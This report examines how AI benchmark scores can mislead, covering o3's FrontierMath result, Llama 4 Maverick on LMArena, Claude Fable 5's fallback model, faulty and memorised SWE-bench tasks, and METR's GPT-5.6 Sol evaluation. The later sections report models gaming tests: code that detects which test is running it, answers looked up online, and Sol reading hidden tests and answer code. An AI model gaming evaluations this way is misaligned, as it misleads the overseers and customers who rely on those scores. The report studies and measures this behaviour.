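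Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December, Business Ghana reported. Optimising the product this way was reasonable, since few customers would pay for the computation behind the December scores, but customers who chose o3 for its 25% score probably got a model that couldn't match it. The most likely explanation for the difference is some combination of a different model and less computation. Separating the two effects would require running the December model under Epoch AI's conditions, and OpenAI never released that model.

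### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

The public learned on the day of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI asked for it before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a funder but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them until a later statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

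OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

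Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has the answers can use them to improve its harness. Access alone wouldn't explain why the released model did worse, because OpenAI had access throughout, but it is a good reason to want someone else to measure the score. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said after the announcement that Epoch AI couldn't yet vouch for the 25%.

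The 50 problems with secret solutions allow a rough check. If a model scored far higher on the problems whose answers OpenAI has than on these 50, this would suggest that it had learned from those answers. But with only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the check would miss a small advantage.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start of future projects. It also publishes a list of paid work in *Support us*. The list includes OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath and a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data for OpenAI, but it may omit contracts under $30,000.

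In June 2026, Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems. Neither of o3's scores is comparable with a score on the corrected version.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the chatbot arena

LMArena, which used to be called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor to the website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into points. A model with $R_A$ points should beat a model with $R_B$ points with probability

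$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, while one with a 10-point lead wins just over 51%. When many models have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 for anyone to download. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Those 1417 points put the experimental version in second place. The post also invited readers to download Maverick, without explaining that the download was a different model from the experimental version.

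LMArena added the released version to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were longer than those of other models, had more formatting and contained many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Length and formatting had helped it, but voters may also have liked something the adjustment missed, such as a friendlier tone.

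LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had optimised this one for chat (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly. Setup problems may explain some early complaints, but they don't explain why Meta used a custom model on the leaderboard.

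The released Maverick was a better model than its 32nd place on the arena suggests. The Decoder noted that arena differences between models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above two widely used Claude models. On Artificial Analysis' index of standard tests, Maverick at first scored 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. Meta's claim misled readers mostly about how much people would enjoy talking to the released model.

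### Testing many versions in private

Meta had tried many more versions on the arena than the one it advertised. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. The total was 43 including the arena's separate leaderboard for images. The paper also identified 10 private models from Google and none from academic groups. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the arena, so they had a stake in the rules.

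A developer that tests many versions and keeps the best one can expect a higher score than a developer that tests one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will be about 1.5σ above the average, and the best of 27 about 2σ above it.

Some of the variation in scores between versions comes from luck in the voting, and a version that scored high by luck will drop back as new votes come in. The rest comes from real differences between versions, and the gain from picking the best version on those differences will last. Whether that gain also makes the model more useful to its customers depends on how closely they resemble the arena's voters.

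The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave two figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrive. Its estimate seems to cover only luck, while the simulation was meant to represent versions that differ in quality, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

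Singh and colleagues also tested the arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. LMArena is right that the result doesn't show a fault in the scoring, but a developer that can discard the lower of two scores benefits from this noise.

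The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors of the difference, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them. Nine models ranked between the two. Cohere had considered both versions finalists for release.

Private tests may also give developers useful training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

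LMArena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity to test. It had tested nine versions for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. The reply disappointed Willison because a developer can still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores secret.

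The rules LMArena published in May 2025 address part of the problem. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use, which rules out another entry like the experimental Maverick. If a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel before release, the score is "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes, which should remove most of the luck from the score. But LMArena still shares the scores of unreleased versions only with the developer, so someone who sees an arena rank in a launch post can't tell how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

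### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. These are classifiers, programs that screen requests for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of advanced AI models. They also look for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another.

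In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. In the API, a flagged request fails by default and the developer receives a reason, but the developer can turn on fallback to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

The system card's summary table has a separate column for each configuration, with a note that Fable 5's scores include answers from Opus 4.8. But only 4 of the 26 rows have a score for both. Fifteen rows, including Humanity's Last Exam and a set of biology problems, have a score only for Mythos 5, which most readers can't use because it is for vetted partners. Anthropic's explanation is that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 wherever the classifiers don't trigger.

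The four complete rows mostly support this. The two configurations scored 80.3% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and both scored 85.0% on a test of computer use. The exception is Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. A safeguard triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks.

Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did the whole benchmark itself. If it had done equally well on the tasks it took over, and Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the others, the combined score would have been

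$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9\%$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Perhaps the flagged tasks were harder than average, or Opus 4.8 struggled to continue work that another model had started. Chance could also produce a gap of this size.

Anthropic reported no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench because its classifiers block the main task of reconstructing a compiled program. A score that blended Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 results would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

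### How outside testers scored Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares the different ways outside testers handled fallback. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch and found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. It counted those answers as Fable 5's, and the blended score of 64.9 was the highest on the index.

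Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one with refused questions sent to Opus 4.8 as a fallback and one with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, at 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, dropping from 2nd place to 94th. That difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied a large part of the higher score.

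The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, the test of multi-step professional work. They ran it in Claude Code, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change in a separate log. A tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators checked it and reported results both for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and for the whole exam.

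| Tasks on Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Tasks that Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% | – |
| Whole exam | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The figures for Fable 5 are slightly inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of the tasks, the weighted average would be 21.0% instead of 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently. Either way, Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, Opus 4.8 scored only 15.8%, so the new model was clearly better than its fallback.

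ARC Prize published no verified score for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its private puzzles, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### Which Fable 5 score to use

A customer who works in Anthropic's apps, or who has turned on fallback, should use the blended score, because it includes the same two models the customer will get. It will be a good guide only if the customer's requests trigger the safeguards about as often as the benchmark's questions do. A biology company could get Opus 4.8 most of the time, while an accounting firm might rarely get it.

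Fallback is off by default in the API. For software developers who leave it off, the score that counts refusals as failures is the better guide, since a refused request produces no answer. On GPQA Diamond, their results would be closer to the 55.56% score than to the 93.18%.

The tasks Fable 5 completed alone show how well it does the work it accepts. The safeguards remove certain subjects from that set, so a fair comparison requires the rival's score on the same tasks, as in the first row of the table above.

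The Mythos 5 score measures what the weights can do without the extra safeguards. Vetted customers need this figure, and so does anyone assessing how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

Scores that include safeguards may also go out of date quickly. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured broad coverage in the classifiers to launch sooner, and that it planned to make them more precise. If fewer harmless requests trigger a fallback, Fable 5's scores can rise without any change to its weights. By 11 June, Anthropic had already replaced its safeguard against AI development. The first version altered the model's abilities while it was running, and the replacement passes the request to an Opus model. Results from AI development tests run in the first two days may therefore not apply to the product after the change.

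### Phrases that identify the tested version

Developers often disclose which version they tested in a few words beside the score or in a footnote.

| Phrase | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| "final snapshot" | The developer tested the finished weights, but perhaps without the safeguards that customers have. |
| "near-final snapshot" | The developer tested an earlier copy, and later training may have changed the score. |
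| "helpful-only" | The model lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so customers can't get this version. |
| "preview", "experimental" or "chat version" | The released model may be different, as with o3 and Maverick. |
| "high compute" | The model may have used more computation than customers can buy. |
| "production safeguards, including fallback" | A weaker model may have done some of the work. |
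| "not reproducible via the public API" | Customers can't repeat the test through the ordinary programming interface. |

A general statement near the start of a card can have exceptions much later. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 card's introduction that it used final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". More than 240 pages later, it says in a footnote to the ProgramBench results that Opus 4.8's scores came from a near-final snapshot. The introduction is still accurate because it covers only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the footnote matters to anyone comparing those models with Opus 4.8.

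Comparing full model names can also show that the tested model isn't the released one. The arena entry behind Meta's claim was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which didn't match the name on the download page. A matching name is weaker evidence that the models are the same, because OpenAI used the name o3 for both the model it announced in December and the different one it released in April.

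## A benchmark that stopped measuring ability: SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark score can mislead because the test is faulty, even if the developer tested the right model, described the setup and reported the result accurately. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in August 2024. Developers routinely cited scores on it to show how well their models wrote software. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

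### How a past bug fix becomes a task

Open-source projects keep a public record of their bug fixes. A user describes a bug in a post called an issue, a programmer proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they approve it. The programmer often adds tests that check the fix. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned 2,294 of these fixes from twelve Python projects into tasks.

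The model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second group already passes and should still pass, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Programmers wrote these tests to check their own changes, so a different but equally good repair may fail them. Some issues were also too vague, and some tests failed on certain computers regardless of the code. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500. "Verified" therefore means that engineers considered the tasks fair, not that the tasks represent programming work in general. Epoch AI describes them as mostly simple bugs in a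 small set of well-known projects.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

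In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. The tests for one task imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The model received a description of only one, but the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had miscellaneous faults.

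The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them, and an unfair test is a common reason for failing. If the other 362 tasks were all fair, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, because o3 may have passed some unfair tasks by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing the original fix from its training data.

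*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, lists a score of 93.9%. The highest possible score without passing any of the 82 faulty tasks is 83.6%, so the model must have passed at least 51 of them on average. It may have guessed the missing details from each project's conventions, or it may have seen the published fixes in training. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

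An audit of often-failed tasks will also miss most tests that accept wrong fixes, because models usually pass those tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such tests by asking Claude models to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One piece of code checked whether two particular test functions were running it and changed its behavior only if they were.

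These percentages are much higher than the share of ordinary solutions that pass wrongly, because the models were trying to fool the tests. Rajan also counted any difference in behaviour from the original repair. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case described in the issue on only 21.8% of tasks. The 49 tasks came from two of the twelve projects.

### Memorised repairs

The issues, repairs and tests are all public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI noticed this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

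OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced published fixes or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the correct line numbers after receiving only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the examples it published by hand. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered.

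*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for a different group of models. The researchers revealed each issue piece by piece, without the code, and had people judge whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

A model might remember something about a task without the memory helping to solve it, so Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and rearranged the code without changing what it did.

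| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, all 500 tasks | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all 500 tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, all 500 tasks | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the drop came from the new names. The last row is a check on whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, but it is weak because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks. The same proportional drop as on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks, a difference small enough for chance to hide.

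A model's familiarity with a project helps people who work on that project, such as programmers working on Django, one of the twelve in the benchmark. It doesn't help a company with private code, so the score on disguised code is probably the better guide for that company.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Real projects apply a higher standard than passing the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review code as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. They reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

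The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% to get an adjusted score. If maintainers accepted a model's repairs on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

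METR's error estimate leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from only 47 repairs. But even if the true rate were two standard errors lower, a gap of about 16 points would remain.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to the style or to departures from the project's standards. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Its result is a reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can take over 60% of a project's bug reports. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models released in 2026.

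A review by METR seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers examined 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected repair on only one task. However, a test that would reject good repairs may go unnoticed if the models produced only bad ones. The sample is also too small to settle the question, since one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

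### What system cards disclosed at the time

Release documents did disclose some of the choices behind these scores, such as OpenAI's reporting of results on only 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks would be 71.6% on all 500 if the missing tasks counted as failures, so a reader needs to know about the omission before comparing the score with a rival's.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about four pages on decontamination, which means keeping test material out of training data. Opus 4.5 was still one of the models that later recited repairs to GPT-5, so any steps Anthropic took did not prevent all memorisation.

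For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each solution came from memory, looking for signs such as copied comments. It then checked the scores with suspicious solutions removed. *Section 6*, a summary of that chapter, reports that the results held up however strict the cut-off was. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%. But the method could miss solutions where the model remembered only a name like `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself, and on the faulty tasks, remembering the name may be enough to pass.

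Anthropic also disclosed that it ran a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, in an internal harness. Readers can allow for a custom harness or a missing subset once they know about it. But they couldn't have learned about the unfair tests from the cards, because every developer used the same tests and had no reason to list them.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages. They often need changes to several files, and they include written requirements that clarify the task. OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

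OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

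Developers could report scores on this benchmark correctly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own harness. But reproducing a score does not correct any faults in the tasks.

Models could also look up the answers online or in project histories left in the test files. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, the coding-tool company, blocked both routes. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drops for OpenAI's models were generally smaller. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June because models were copying answers. After the change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness moved ahead of Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's.

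Anthropic's September system card still lists SWE-bench Pro first in its summary table, with 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The section on the benchmark doesn't mention OpenAI's audit or whether Fable 5.1 had internet access. If it did, part of its 16.6-point lead could come from looking up answers.

The following month, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When they rewrote a task's instructions to correct a fault, an engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone, to show that it contained enough information. They also cut off internet access during the test and graded each solution on a clean copy of the project.

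| Model | SWE-bench Pro, in Anthropic's card | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | 99.1% |
| Opus 5 | 79.2% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% |

Fable 5.1's lead over Sol shrinks to 3.6 points. Sol's score in the card implies that it failed about 259 tasks, but Sol failed only 29 on V2. Even if all 89 discarded tasks were among its earlier failures, about 140 of the other failures must have come from faults in the tasks or differences in setup. Fable 5.1 is still ahead of Sol by more than chance would explain, but its small lead over Opus 5 disappears. Dan and colleagues warn against treating such small differences between the best models as differences in ability.

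The V2 scores may be somewhat too high. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by studying tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so the repairs may have helped these models more than others. The original code fixes are also public and older than the models, so the models may have memorised them. Rajan tried to pass the tests for 100 of the repaired tasks without solving the tasks, and succeeded on 23.

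Some newer benchmarks don't build their tasks from published fixes. Experts wrote the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) from scratch, and 76 of them are private. The tasks in DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis chose as its replacement, are also original. Anthropic's card described a review of failed attempts only, but Rajan had AI reviewers check 1,344 passing solutions from DeepSWE's public leaderboard. The reviewers judged 12, or just under 1%, to be wrong.

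## METR and GPT-5.6 Sol: an outside test that gave three answers

SWE-bench Pro became a poor measure of programming skill partly because models copied answers instead of solving the tasks. Cheating can also distort the results of an independent evaluator with early access to a model. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, could complete on its own. METR got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

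### From human working time to a time horizon

Those are hours of human work. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. It rates a model by the length of task the model completes half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow time. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about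 25% higher. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

The model then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that cheated, and METR normally marks those as failures. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as the tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

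Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 0.6. The curve predicts it will succeed on 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 65% at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as 24 minutes for 80%.

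The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 2 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

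An employer can't hand over all work below the horizon either. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The people timed on the tasks were also new to them, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

METR's chart of these horizons became famous for its trend. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

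### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR more than ordinary customers get. According to METR, OpenAI supplied the final snapshot, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR had the final snapshot, so its test avoided the problem with o3, where the tested model and the released one were different. But as with o3, the same name came to cover more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement to the system card, records that ChatGPT switched to an updated Sol on 6 August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. METR's June results don't cover the August model.

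METR began testing Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its usual set of software tasks, and found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same harness, ReAct. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol found out about the hidden tests for grading its work. In another, it accessed hidden code that described the expected answer.

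| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

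A model's cheating rate can vary between tests, and METR believes that the harness's instructions and a task's exact wording can affect it. On the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, fewer than the 15% for GPT-5.5. METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list in May, so readers can't make the same comparison on METR's tasks.

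### Why the three estimates are so far apart

A few long tasks can move the result by hundreds of hours. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the test also has five 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the success rates at these two lengths gives the following horizons.

| Successes on the five 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 50 hours |
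| 4 of 5 | None, because the curve never falls to 50% |

With three successes, the model is still above 50% on the longest tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the test. The evaluator has to extend the curve past the data, where a slight change in slope greatly shifts the point where it crosses 50%. Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra doubling adds more hours than the one before. METR's real curve uses many more tasks than this example, so each one matters less, but cheating on several of the longest ones has the same effect.

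Counting the cheating attempts as failures suits a customer who wants to know how much finished work to expect, because a program that only fools its tests is useless. But this rule may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had found no shortcut.

Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with engineering it didn't do. The exploits show some skill, mostly at finding weaknesses in software, but the time horizon doesn't measure that.

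Discarding the cheating attempts probably favours the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. If Sol also cheated mostly when it was stuck, many of the discarded attempts would otherwise have failed. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

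If Sol had not cheated, each of those attempts would have either succeeded or failed, so its horizon without cheating was probably between the 11.3-hour and 270-hour estimates, provided METR caught all the cheating. If METR missed some, even 11.3 hours is too high. METR could have rerun the test with instructions that ruled out the exploits more explicitly, but the new result would have been harder to compare with those of earlier models.

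The scoring rule made less difference for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

Anyone who quotes the 11.3-hour figure should also give the rule and the interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The same rule applies to every model in this comparison, but the rule penalises Sol most because Sol cheated the most.

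### What METR concluded without a usable score

METR nevertheless believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also believed that, for AI self-improvement, Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which METR doesn't list. OpenAI's system card has results that point the same way, although METR may have seen others. In one test, models tried to find 41 real bugs that had come up in OpenAI's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did better than its predecessors but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another, each model had five hours and one powerful processor to improve a small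 language model. Sol beat GPT-5.5 but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't reliably carry out a full training plan.

A model with those weaknesses is unlikely to run an AI laboratory's research by itself, so METR's conclusion is plausible. But OpenAI ran these tests, and outsiders can't repeat the ones that use its private experiments. The trend is independent of OpenAI, but it shows only what a typical new model can do. It would not have revealed whether Sol was an unusually large advance, which is one of the things an outside test is meant to detect.

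METR's conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's system card places Sol below the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than "Critical". METR ruled out only "Critical", so its report doesn't confirm OpenAI's classification.

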